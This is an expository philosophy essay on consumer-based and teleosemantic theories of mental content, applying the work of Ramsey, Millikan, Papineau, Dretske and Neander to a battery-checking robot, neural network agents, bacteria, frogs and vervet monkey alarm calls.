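# Action-guiding representation and consumer-based accounts of content in artificial agents

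## What it means for an internal state to be about something

A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or aboutness, and they have long disagreed over how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons or a number in a computer's memory, could have it. Consumer-based accounts hold that what a state is about depends on the system that uses it and on how the world must be for that use to succeed. Philosophers first developed these accounts for animals and people, and now also apply them to robots, trained neural networks and language models.

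A robot that delivers parcels around a building might have a variable in its memory that switches on when the battery voltage falls below a threshold. While the variable is on, the robot suspends its deliveries and drives to its charging dock. Real robots work much like this. Nav2, an open-source package for robot navigation, has a variable named `is_battery_low_` that becomes true when the battery reading is at or below a set minimum.

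An engineer would probably say that the variable means "the voltage is low". It could also be read as "I will soon stop", since stopping is the thing to avoid, or as "go to the dock", since that is where the robot goes. All three readings fit the wiring diagram, which shows a sensor feeding a comparator, the comparator setting the variable, and the variable redirecting the motors. We can distinguish them only by also looking at the world around the robot.

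| Situation while the variable is on | "The voltage is low" | "Without a charge I shall soon stop" | "Go to the dock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is nearly empty and the robot docks | True | True | Satisfied |
| The battery is half full, a steep ramp drags the voltage down for a moment, and the robot docks | True | False | Satisfied |
| The battery is full, a sensor wire is loose, and the robot docks | False | False | Satisfied |
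| The battery is nearly empty and a locked door keeps the robot from the dock | True | True | Unsatisfied |

The middle gloss in the table has an added condition. Without it, "I shall soon stop" would be false whenever the robot reached the dock in time, so the variable would be in error exactly when the arrangement worked.

The variable's name doesn't determine what it is about either. If a programmer renamed it `door_open`, the robot would dock as before. In Nav2, the same variable can track either voltage or percentage of charge, depending on a setting, and the component that checks for a low battery returns "SUCCESS" when it finds one. Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics" in AI programs in a 1976 paper.

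### Vehicle, content and error

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical or computational state that does the representing, here a single bit of memory. The *content* is what it represents as being the case, or as to be done. The bit has the same effect on the motors whether the battery is empty or the sensor wire is loose, but its content is correct in the first case and, on the engineer's reading, mistaken in the second. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts this among the most puzzling features of content. Correctness depends on conditions outside the system that make no difference to the processing inside it, yet we use it to explain failures, as when we say the robot made a wasted trip *because* the variable misrepresented the battery.

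A state that cannot be wrong hardly counts as a representation, so a theory of content must allow for error. The theory that a variable is about whatever switches it on does not. If a loose wire can also switch on a variable meant to indicate low voltage, then under this theory the variable's content is "the voltage is low or the wire is loose", and it is correct in both cases. The same applies to anything else that would switch the variable on by mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes it.

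Statistics alone will not rescue the theory. On Shea's definition, an item's being in state F carries correlational information about another item's being in state G if and only if

P(G | F) ≠ P(G),

that is, if learning of F changes the probability of G. The robot's variable passes this test for the voltage, the remaining charge, the distance driven since the last visit to the dock and quite likely the time of day. Picking the strongest correlation does no better, for that will usually be with a close neighbour in the causal chain (the sensor's output, say) and not with anything the robot needs to deal with.

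A representation's content is also distinct from its *target*, the thing it is aimed at on a particular occasion. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, *cat* is the content, and the error is a mismatch between them. With the loose wire, the target is a full battery and the content, if the engineer is right, is that the voltage is low.

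### Producers, consumers and functions

The robot's variable sits between two mechanisms. The *producer* is the system whose function is to make the representation under certain conditions, here the sensor and comparator. The *consumer* is the system whose function is to behave differently depending on whether the representation is present, here the routine that plans the robot's route. The word "consumer" can suggest a little reader inside the machine, who would need a mind of its own. Nothing of the kind is intended. As Shea explains the idea, the consumer merely reacts to the intermediate state in a particular way, and by doing so copes with something to which it has no direct access. (Shea's own theory, as it happens, does without dedicated consumers.)

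Both definitions depend on *function*, meaning what a thing is for. Most theorists in this tradition explain function by history: a thing's function is the effect for which selection preserved things of its type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it kept ancestral animals alive and so explains why there are hearts today. Because function depends on history rather than present abilities, a thing can fail to perform its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Robert Cummins instead identifies a part's function with its contribution to what the whole system does. Critics object that a part that can no longer contribute would then have no function to fail at. Some defenders reply that malfunction is just statistical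 abnormality, others that biology can do without the notion of malfunction. On the historical account, selection can also happen through learning. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, which makes producing the smile a function of the clapping, regardless of what evolution favoured.

*Teleosemantic* theories explain content by functions of this sort, whether the producer's, the consumer's or both. They can therefore account for error in the robot, because the comparator's function is to register a low battery, and with a loose wire it fails to do so. A *consumer-based account* explains content mainly by the consumer's function. In the robot's case, the content depends on what the trip to the dock is for and what must be true for the trip to achieve that purpose. Ruth Millikan's theory works roughly this way.

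### Three questions

The discussion so far has assumed that the variable represents something. Whether it does depends on what makes a state a representation and not just another cause in a chain, which is the question of representational status. The philosopher William Ramsey calls the task of answering it the "job description challenge". Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, collects cases that a good answer must exclude. A door stop does not represent the instruction to stop here. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to call them a command to do so. If the robot's variable merely relays signals from sensor to motors, it may not be a representation either, in which case it has no content for the three glosses to describe.

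The content question assumes that a state is a representation and asks why it has this content and no other. Teleological theorists have spent most of their effort on this question. Shea does not separate it from the question of what makes a state a representation, and offers a single account meant to answer both. One reason to keep the questions separate is that a rule that assigned content to anything with a function would assign content to a doorstop, which represents nothing.

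The robot's state could be read as "the voltage is low" or as "go to the dock", which are different kinds of content. Ward uses Patrick Butlin's definition, in which *descriptive* content concerns how things are and can be true or false, while *directive* content concerns what the consumer is to do and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Other sources, including the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, call them "indicative" and "imperative". Beliefs are the standard example of states with descriptive content, and desires and intentions are the standard examples for directive content. In a machine as simple as the robot, it is not obvious what makes a state's content descriptive or directive, because a single bit both follows the battery and steers the wheels. Millikan holds that some states have both kinds of content at once and calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations.

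### Derived and underived content

An encyclopedia has *derived* content, which depends on the people who write and read it. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe such content as depending on external interpreters and social conventions. A state's content is *underived* if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of that state. Shea argues that the representational theory of the mind requires some underived content. Words plausibly mean what they do because of the thoughts of the people who use them. If those thoughts in turn got their meaning from an interpreter, that interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on without end. A theory of underived content therefore cannot rest on a designer's purposes, since purposes are themselves about things. This makes it difficult to attribute underived content to the robot, whose comparator has its function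 because an engineer wanted it there.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines a vending machine with a coin detector built to accept US quarters. It also accepts Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which the American mints struck from the same stock. If the machine is moved to Panama, its accepting state is physically unchanged, but a US quarter is now the slug. Dennett, siding with Millikan, says that the state's meaning changes at once if somebody chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the machine arrived by accident, the meaning changes only when somebody there puts it to use. Fodor and John Searle would accept this for vending machines, which they think have only derived content, but not for people, because they hold that there is a deeper fact about what people's thoughts mean.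 Dennett replies that the same rules of interpretation apply to people and that the deeper fact is an illusion. If he is right, the robot's variable may be crude, but being an artefact does not make it different in kind from human thoughts.

Shea describes how a machine could acquire functions that no designer gave it. Suppose a device assembled by accident reliably travels to a certain spot. At first, arriving there does not count as success. But if a power source is then placed at the spot and the device recharges there for a while, its past arrivals help to explain why it is still running and still disposed to go there. If a disturbance then sends it elsewhere, that is a failure, which a misrepresentation inside the device can explain. The delivery robot also keeps itself running by visiting its dock, but it is a poor test of Shea's proposal because its engineers already intended the function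 it would acquire by recharging.

### Artificial agents

Unlike the delivery robot, most agents in the current debate do not follow a rule that someone wrote. If a neural network replaced the robot's program, the network's *inputs* would be numbers, such as the voltage reading, the robot's position and the pixels of a camera image. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. Layers of units feed further layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each available action. The learned mapping from inputs to actions is the agent's *policy*, often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s.

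Training sets the weights. In *supervised learning* each example comes with a correct answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so as to shrink the gap between the network's output and that answer. One could record a human operator driving the robot for a month and train the network to copy the operator's choices. *Reinforcement learning* supplies no correct answers. The network acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward (say +1 for each parcel delivered and −100 for running flat in a corridor), and the algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more probable. Its usual target is the expected value of the sum

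r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Neither method requires anyone to define a variable for a low battery. If the network learns to dock in time, some pattern of activation presumably does the old variable's work, but no engineer put it there or gave it a name, and an engineer's intention is a much less promising source for its content.

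A *language model* is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, with the text itself supplying the correct answers. Developers then train it further on sample responses, and by reinforcement learning on human ratings or on tasks whose results a program can check. The model produces only text. It becomes a *language agent* when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The program treats part of the output as commands (such as to run a search, execute code or send the robot to bay four), carries them out, adds the results to the text and runs the model again.

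### Information that nothing uses

Suppose the original robot also has a thermometer on its battery, and the reading goes to a memory cell that no other part of the program consults. The cell carries information about the battery's temperature. That information could be useful, since batteries run down sooner in the cold, but the robot would behave the same without the cell.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws four distinctions that help describe such cases: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could use, and whether later stages actually use it. The thermometer cell meets every condition except the last. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but not in a usable format, because the information is so entangled that a simple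 readout can recover it only after much further processing.

Researchers have to find out by experiment which parts of a trained network use a given internal state, because they can't look it up. Many train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads some property off the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form that a simple decoder could use. Baker and colleagues mention an image network trained only to sort objects into categories. A linear decoder can also recover the objects' pose from the network's middle layers, although the sorting task didn't require it. To show that a system uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*, an experiment that changes the internal state and measures the effect on behaviour. Neuroscientists have done this with monkeys that judge which way a field of dots is drifting. Various parts of the nervous system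 may carry information about the motion, but interfering with the visual area MT alters the monkeys' decisions, which is a large part of the case for saying that MT represents the direction.

Computer scientists often call any activation that depends on the input a representation, and Baker and colleagues don't object to this usage for the purposes it serves. Consumer-based accounts also require that something have the function of responding to the activation. Nothing has that function for the thermometer cell, so on these accounts it is about nothing, however closely it tracks the temperature. The robot's battery variable does have a consumer, and switching the variable on by hand would confirm this, because the robot would drive to the dock. But this wouldn't show whether the variable means that the voltage is low, that a stop is coming, or that the robot should go to the dock, because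 the robot would drive there in each case.

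## Content fixed by what successful use requires, 1927–1993

Frank Ramsey's half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore on the analysis of judgment, describes a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because eating them has made it ill. (This is the Cambridge philosopher, not the William Ramsey of the job description challenge.) Ramsey remarked that one can say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it abstains from them because of its bad experiences. He thought that a pragmatist view of such a belief might well be correct. On that view, the belief is about poison because the chicken's actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". If they are harmless, the chicken misses a meal and gains nothing by it.

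Ramsey then proposed more generally that any actions might count as a belief that p if p is necessary and sufficient for their usefulness, and that the belief is true if the actions are useful. The bad experiences explain how the chicken acquired its habit, but the content depends on what must be true for the habit to be useful.

### Success semantics

Ramsey discussed the chicken in one paragraph, before turning to beliefs that people express in words, and did not mention what the chicken wants. A chicken that had the same belief about the caterpillars but wanted to be ill would eat them. Later philosophers therefore took a belief to be an inner state that causes action only together with a desire, and they measured usefulness by whether that desire is satisfied. They drew from Ramsey the principle that a belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions that the belief and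 a desire together cause would satisfy that desire.

Jamie Whyte turned this into a theory in a 1990 paper, "Success Semantics". In Whyte's version:

> A belief has the truth condition p if p guarantees that, whatever desire the belief combines with, the resulting action satisfies that desire.

The words "whatever desire" matter because the same belief can lead to different actions, depending on what the person wants. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will open the fridge door if they want milk, walk past the shop if they want to avoid buying more than they need, and shut the fridge door firmly if they want to keep the cat from drinking the milk. Each of these actions succeeds only if there is milk in the fridge.

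The first difficulty for success semantics is that actions depend on more than one belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that opening a fridge also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is, where one is standing and what one's arms can do. The philosopher David Papineau, who adopted a version of the theory, proposed applying its formula to whole sets of beliefs and then comparing sets that share a member. If one set needs both p and q for success, and another needs both p and r, the shared belief presumably contributes p. But even if every belief in a set is true, success is not guaranteed. Opening a fridge requires gravity and breathable air, about which the agent may have no beliefs, and the laws of nature may leave some outcomes to chance. *Success Semantics: Motivations, Problems, and Solutions*, a University of Alberta thesis that defends the theory, gives up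 the guarantee and adopts Bence Nanay's suggestion that an accurate representation makes success more probable. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) counts the theory's main problems as unsolved.

### Where desires get their content

A more basic objection is that the formula explains the content of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires, which have content too. The natural way to define a desire's content is as whatever outcome the actions it causes would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true, but then each definition depends on the other.

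These two definitions leave far too much open, though defining two states together is not a fault in itself. Suppose the chicken's inner states mean "these caterpillars are poisonous" and "let me not eat poison". Avoiding the caterpillars then satisfies the desire if the belief is true. The same is true if the states mean "these caterpillars are sacred" and "let me not eat anything sacred". Both pairs fit both definitions, and so do any number of others.

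Whyte's solution was to identify *basic desires*, whose content can be stated without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is for the outcome that ends the desire and, by ending it, strengthens the agent's tendency to repeat whatever led to that outcome. For example, a meal ends hunger and makes the animal more likely to return to where it found the food. A blow to the stomach may also end hunger, but it doesn't make the animal more likely to seek another blow. Once the content of the basic desires is fixed, the formula gives content to the beliefs that serve them, and those beliefs give content to further desires.

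Whyte saw that a desire's satisfaction condition can't simply be whatever outcome ends and reinforces the desire. If a friend slips cherries into somebody's handbag unnoticed, the desire to have cherries is satisfied but does not go away. Good imitation cherries make a desire for real ones go away without satisfying it. Whyte therefore required that the outcome would still end and reinforce the desire however much the agent's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi replied that what counts as an improvement depends on what the agent wants, which makes the account circular again. The reply seems right. An ability to tell subatomic particles apart is irrelevant to whether someone wants cherries, and we can't say which abilities are relevant without already knowing what the person wants. Jake Chandler also objected to the next step, which derives the truth conditions of beliefs from basic desires.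 A belief can combine with many desires, so its truth condition also depends on desires that are not basic, and their content remains unexplained.

Papineau used biology to break the circle. In the 1993 version of his theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "desire-first", a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. Some process of selection, over generations or within one animal's learning, favoured the desire because it had that effect. Since this account of desire doesn't mention belief, it can be used to define a belief's truth condition as the condition that guarantees the satisfaction of the desires the belief acts with. In the chicken's case, selection favoured an aversion to food that makes chickens ill, not an aversion to the sacred.

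The obvious counterexamples to Papineau's account are desires that selection could never have favoured. A man may want to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which nobody has wanted before, or may want sunny weather, which no desire has ever helped to bring about. Papineau can answer that once some simple beliefs and desires have content, the concepts in them do too, and people can combine those concepts to form new desires. The answer is plausible, but nobody can assess it properly without an account of how concepts get their content.

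Another difficulty is that a desire for water has several effects. It gets water into the mouth, then into the blood, and eventually contributes to survival and offspring, and selection favoured it for all of these. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, separates them using Karen Neander's idea of a *specific function*. The specific function of a part is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where it first appears as a part. Hearts help to carry oxygen round the body, but a heart has not failed if the lungs supply no oxygen, because its specific function is to pump. Similarly, a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach then makes no use of it.

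### Millikan's theory

Ruth Millikan's theory also rests on selection, but it does not begin with desires, so it applies to creatures that have none. She set it out in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and, more briefly, in "Biosemantics" (1989). In *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, Millikan (1991) explains why the theory needs more than one step. A theory that only specifies a relation between true representations and the world cannot distinguish false representations from things that are not representations at all, because both lack that relation.

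Millikan starts from *proper functions*, the past effects of a thing that explain why selection or copying produced more of it. Having a proper function is not enough to make a thing about something. Millikan (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, observes that the stomach has the purpose of digesting food and the blink reflex has the purpose of keeping out sand, and that both can fail, though neither is about anything.

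A representation needs a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has fitted to work together. The consumer has proper functions of its own, and consumers of its kind still exist because they sometimes performed those functions in the past. Millikan calls the way they succeeded on those occasions *Normal*, capitalized to distinguish it from the usual way. A Normal condition is one that the explanation of those successes must include.

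The last element is a *mapping rule*, which pairs each member of a set of possible representations with a state of affairs, so that a change in the representation goes with a corresponding change in what it represents. The rule that gives the content is the one that had to hold for the consumer to do its work in the Normal way. Millikan distinguishes the content of a factual representation from its functions, which may be of many kinds. The content lies in how the representation performs those functions, by corresponding to some condition that its consumers rely on.

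The consumer has to determine which rule maps a state to its content, because the producer leaves too many candidates. Every correlation between the state and something else supplies a rule, and most of these rules don't help explain why the consumer's responses were beneficial.

### The beaver and the bacterium

When a beaver senses danger, it smacks the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. The producer and consumers of this signal are whole animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the signal as a splash together with its place and time, so there are as many possible signals as there are places and times for splashing. The rule pairs a splash at place l and time t with danger at l and t, so a later splash is paired with danger at that later time.

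Other rules fit the splashes at least as well. A splash at l and t nearly always occurs because something startled a beaver at l and t, so splashes correlate more closely with startled beavers than with danger. But a beaver that dives because a falling branch startled its neighbour gains nothing and wastes energy. Ancestral beavers gained from diving when there was something to escape from, so an explanation of those gains has to mention danger but need not mention that a beaver was startled.

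Interpreters of Millikan hold that a representation's content includes only conditions specific to that representation. On this view, a beaver's splash means "there is danger here" rather than "there is danger here and the pond has water in it". A beaver cannot dive without water, but the pond has water in it whether or not any beaver splashes.

Honeybees use a richer set of signals, in which the length and direction of a returning bee's waggle run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. Bees that follow the dance fly accordingly. According to Millikan, dancers apparently do not understand their own dances, since they go back to the nectar by the roundabout route they took when they found it, while the others fly straight there.

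Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, argues that many animal signals lack the cooperation between producer and consumer that Millikan's theory requires, and proposes a consumer-based theory instead. Readers often attribute such a theory to Millikan herself, taking her to hold that the producer plays no part in determining content. She rejects that reading, and her later work gives the producer a larger role.

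Certain marine bacteria are a harder case because they have only one way of finding what they need. They cannot live with oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. In northern waters the earth's magnetic field slopes downward towards the north, so a bacterium that swims where its magnets point will swim down into sediment that holds little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. Fred Dretske, whose theory ties a state's content to what it has the function of indicating, at first took this for a clear case of natural error. But the magnets' function may be to indicate either oxygen-free water or magnetic north, since they do the first by doing the second. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they performed it correctly near the bar magnet, and the bacterium's death involved no error.

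Millikan looks instead at the mechanism that swims. Travelling north helped ancestral bacteria only where it led to oxygen-free water. The content is therefore "oxygen-poor water this way", or as the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* put it, "away from oxygen, not towards north". The explanation of past successes has to mention magnetism too, since the bacteria had no other guide, but only to explain how the producer managed to point the right way. If the bacterium had steered by light, the swimming mechanism would still have needed to be pointed towards oxygen-free water. The bar magnet therefore produces a false representation even though nothing is wrong with the organism.

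Frogs that snap at small dark moving things raise the same question in a form that has divided philosophers much more sharply.

### False alarms

Robert Seyfarth and colleagues reported in 1980 that vervet monkeys in Kenya run up into trees when they hear the alarm call for leopards, look up at the call for eagles and look down at the call for snakes. Papineau uses the calls to set out a general schema that no longer depends on desires. A consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B. R then represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. Looking up helps a monkey to survive if there is an eagle about, so that is what the eagle call means. The schema also works inside one monkey, with the visual system as producer and motor control as consumer. It stops the regress of interpreters, because the consumer interprets the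 call by acting in a way that suits eagles and does not need a further thought about them.

Papineau then supposes, without vouching for the zoology, that most eagle calls are false. The monkeys call at fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes as well as at eagles. This would make good sense as a policy. Let c be the cost of a needless glance at the sky, L the cost of missing a real eagle, and p the probability that the thing overhead is one. Calling pays whenever

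pL > c.

If L is a thousand times c, the monkeys do best to call whenever something has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an eagle, and well over 90% of their calls may be false.

On the consumer account, the call still means that an eagle is present, even though its typical cause is a cloud. A theory that took content from typical causes would have trouble with this case. Looking up at a cloud wasted effort, and the call and the response to it survived because of the rare occasions when there was an eagle. Papineau compares sperm, whose function is fertilisation even though nearly all of them die without fertilising anything. Millikan makes the same point about protective colouring, whose function is to hide small animals from predators even though predators eat most of them.

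An action can also succeed when the belief behind it is false. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool by chance halfway there. If a belief were true whenever the action it prompted succeeded, the monkey's belief that there is water in the stream would be true. Papineau replies that the monkey's thirst has achieved its end, but the belief has not performed its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. This reply depends on functions. Ramsey's "if, and only if" has no comparable defence, because the walk was useful even though the belief was false.

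The most awkward cases are beliefs that do some good because they are false. Psychologists have reported that most healthy people overrate their own social standing and that people who judge it accurately tend to be depressed. If the inflated belief has the function of keeping people enterprising, it would perform that function best in people whose standing is low, which is when it is false. Papineau answers that the belief has two functions, as large earlobes might help with both hearing and keeping cool, and that only the function of guiding action towards whatever the person currently wants bears on content. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize because they overrate their popularity, for example, will not win it. This answer seems fair, but it means that not every benefit of a representation helps to fix its content. The theory must therefore specify which benefits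 count, and for beliefs it does so by appealing to desires again.

### The charging robot

The delivery robot has no desires, so success semantics in Whyte's form does not apply to it. In earlier work Papineau thought it a moot point whether talk of representation was appropriate at all for systems without beliefs and desires. The later schema does apply, and so does Millikan's theory. R is the battery variable when it is on, B is the drive to the dock, and E is to keep the robot from running flat somewhere in the building. The drive serves that end if the charge is running out. Of the three readings, then, the variable means roughly "without a charge I shall soon stop". "The voltage is low" plays the part that magnetic north plays for the bacterium, as the means by which the producer finds out. (On Millikan's view the variable may also tell the robot to go to the dock, since a pushmi-pullyu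 representation does both jobs.)

The comparator can therefore work perfectly and still produce a false representation, as it does when the battery is half full and the ramp is steep. A locked door makes the trip fail without making the representation false, because the trip needs an open door whether or not the variable is on. The water in the beavers' pond is the same kind of background condition.

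All this depends on having identified the docking routine's purpose correctly. If its purpose were to keep the battery as full as possible, a trip with a half-full battery would succeed, and the variable would be true on the ramp. The wiring would be the same for either purpose, but the threshold favours the original one, because the reason for having a threshold is to let the robot keep delivering until it has to stop.

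That reason is an engineer's, and the account assumes that the robot's parts have functions. Millikan says they can get them in two ways. Anything that somebody makes for a purpose has that purpose among its proper functions. An artefact also acquires functions when people copy it from earlier ones because of what those earlier ones did. A battery check would have functions of both kinds if people copied it from one robot's software to the next because it keeps robots from getting stranded. Papineau is stricter. He accepts that codes and computer languages can get their functions from conscious designers, but he holds that original representation, whose content is underived, requires natural selection, in a broad sense that includes learning.

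On a historical theory, a system with no history of selection or design has no functions, and so its states have no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact replica of a human being, and one can imagine a storm in a scrapyard doing the same for the robot. The replica robot would drive to its dock whenever its battery ran down, yet its variable would at first represent nothing. Many people find the same conclusion hard to believe about the human replica. Some defenders of the theory accept it and say that a good theory may overrule a few intuitions. Papineau says instead that the theory describes what representation is in the actual world, as chemistry describes what water is, and that no such replica exists. Every working system of representation found so far has a history of selection or design, and understanding how one works requires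 asking what its parts are for. Defenders of success semantics can still reply that the robot's present workings are enough to predict when its trips will succeed.

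## The frog dispute and the demand for information, 1986–2024

A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves within range. The target is usually an insect, but in a laboratory it may be a lead pellet, which the frog takes just as readily. The same kind of state in the frog's visual system triggers the tongue in both cases. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s over whether that state is false when a pellet causes it.

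When a frog eats a small dark moving object that is bad for it, whether the frog has misrepresented the object depends on what its internal state means. The state is false if it means "food here" but true if it means "small dark moving thing here". If it means "fly here", even a nourishing beetle would make it false. Watching frogs snap cannot settle which reading is correct, because the tongue moves in the same way on all three.

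### Food or a small dark moving thing

On Millikan's theory, the content is the condition that the consumer's past successes depended on. The consumer is the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue, and frogs still have it because it brought their ancestors food. The state therefore means "frog food here". The insect's species is irrelevant, and so is its colour, because a pale insect would have been just as nourishing. The best argument for this answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that frogs were nourished by the food itself, not by the light it reflected or its image on the retina.

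Fred Dretske's theory has trouble getting that far. In 1981 Dretske held that a state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and

P(C | R) = 1,

given suitable background conditions. Indication in this sense can't be mistaken, which is why Dretske turned in 1986 to what a state has the function of indicating. The frog then raises the same difficulty as the bacterium's magnets, because its visual state indicates food only by indicating a small dark moving thing. A second way of finding food, such as smell, would not help. The state's function might then be to indicate "a small dark moving thing or a certain smell".

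Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal that can always learn new signs of food has no fixed list of signs for its state to indicate, so the only constant thing the state indicates is the food itself. Philosophers dispute whether this works, and it awkwardly implies that inborn perceptual systems have no determinate content. Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement by 1988.

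Karen Neander also explained content through the system that produces the representation, but replaced indication with causation. On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents whatever the perceptual system was selected to respond to by producing that state. Responding to something here means being caused to change by it. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion, but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog possessed. The content is therefore something like "small dark moving thing here". Such things were often nutritious, which explains why the sensitivity was worth having but is not part of the content.

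Light from the insect also causes the visual state, so Neander added a clause that excludes the light from the state's content because the system responds to the insect by responding to the light, and not the other way round. The theory also allows for error, though in different cases from Millikan's. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, and its visual state is false because a hand is not small.

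Neander's main argument comes from the science of vision. Mainstream theories hold that the visual system represents the surface features of objects before it represents anything deeper, such as whether they are good to eat. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, discusses T5.2 cells in the toad's brain, which respond to a worm-like shape whether or not the thing is prey. An explanation of how those cells work has to mention the shape but need not mention food. Peter Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), proposed that philosophers test a theory by asking whether the contents it assigns fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do, rather than by consulting their intuitions. Schulte, like Neander, concluded that Millikan's theory fails this test.

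This is a good argument about how the frog picks out its target, but it is less persuasive about why snapping keeps frogs alive. That is also a scientific question, and its answer has to mention food. Neander's causal requirement has problems too. Some visual cues to distance are only statistically related to it, and a thought about tomorrow is not caused by tomorrow. Neander could reply to the second point that the theory covers only sensory states, but it would then need to be combined with another theory that covers other mental states.

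Millikan's theory risks the opposite problem of putting too much into the content. A fly does a frog no good if the fly is infected or a crow is standing beside it, so the content might have to be "food that carries no infection, with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing states with that content only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This answer looks weak, because if most insects around a pond are healthy, a small dark moving shape makes healthy food more likely, as well as food. Millikan's answer also makes the content depend partly on the producer, which readers of Millikan's early work had not expected.

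### Whether selection can decide

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that neither side could derive its answer from natural selection. Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's habitat all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Then a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark moving things make the same snaps, eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. We can describe the detector's function either way. If the content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

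Millikan and Neander can both reply that even if two properties always occur together, only one of them may produce a given effect. The frog's eye responds to a fly's small size and dark color rather than its biological order, and the fly feeds the frog because it is nutritious, not because it is dark. Each theory therefore gives a definite answer about what the frog represents in Fodor's imaginary pond.

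The functional theories give different answers, and selection involved both properties. Neander illustrated the general problem with antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture, stayed healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped frogs catch them and so nourished the frogs. Nothing in this chain marks one link as the content, even if flies and small dark things don't always coincide. If Fodor's claim is that no functional theory can give an answer, he was wrong, but the facts about selection aren't enough to decide which theory to use.

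Several philosophers have looked for a position in between. Nicholas Agar combined the candidate contents into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez chose the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which makes the content roughly "fly". In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts fail and offers an "explanation-based" version of teleosemantics.

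Others accept that the frog's state has no single exact content. Bergman (2021) argues that this indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness than a failure to mean anything, and that we have good reason not to expect it in human beliefs. This indeterminacy would also explain why experts still disagree about the frog. Millikan returned to the case in February 2024 with a short article in *Mind & Language*, "Teleosemantics and the Frogs". That November, Withrington (2024) put forward a "causal-behavioral" teleosemantics in *Frogs recognize prey*. Bergman's view is attractive for the frog itself, since nothing the animal does seems to depend on the finer distinctions.

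### The kimu

Indeterminacy is harder to dismiss when the candidate contents are unrelated. In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to make this point against Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads solely because the kimu that have it are out of the valley when the snorf come.

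The kimu benefited from the absence of snorf, not from red itself, so on Millikan's theory B means something like "no snorf here", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski found this incredible, because today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one in front of them. If someone put a red flag in the middle of a pack of snorf, the kimu would readily run down to join them.

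The kimu's behaviour at the flag doesn't settle the question, because it is also consistent with Millikan's theory. On that theory the kimu has a false representation, whereas on Pietroski's view it sees the red correctly and dies because it is attracted to the colour. The underlying question is whether a state can be about something that the animal cannot detect.

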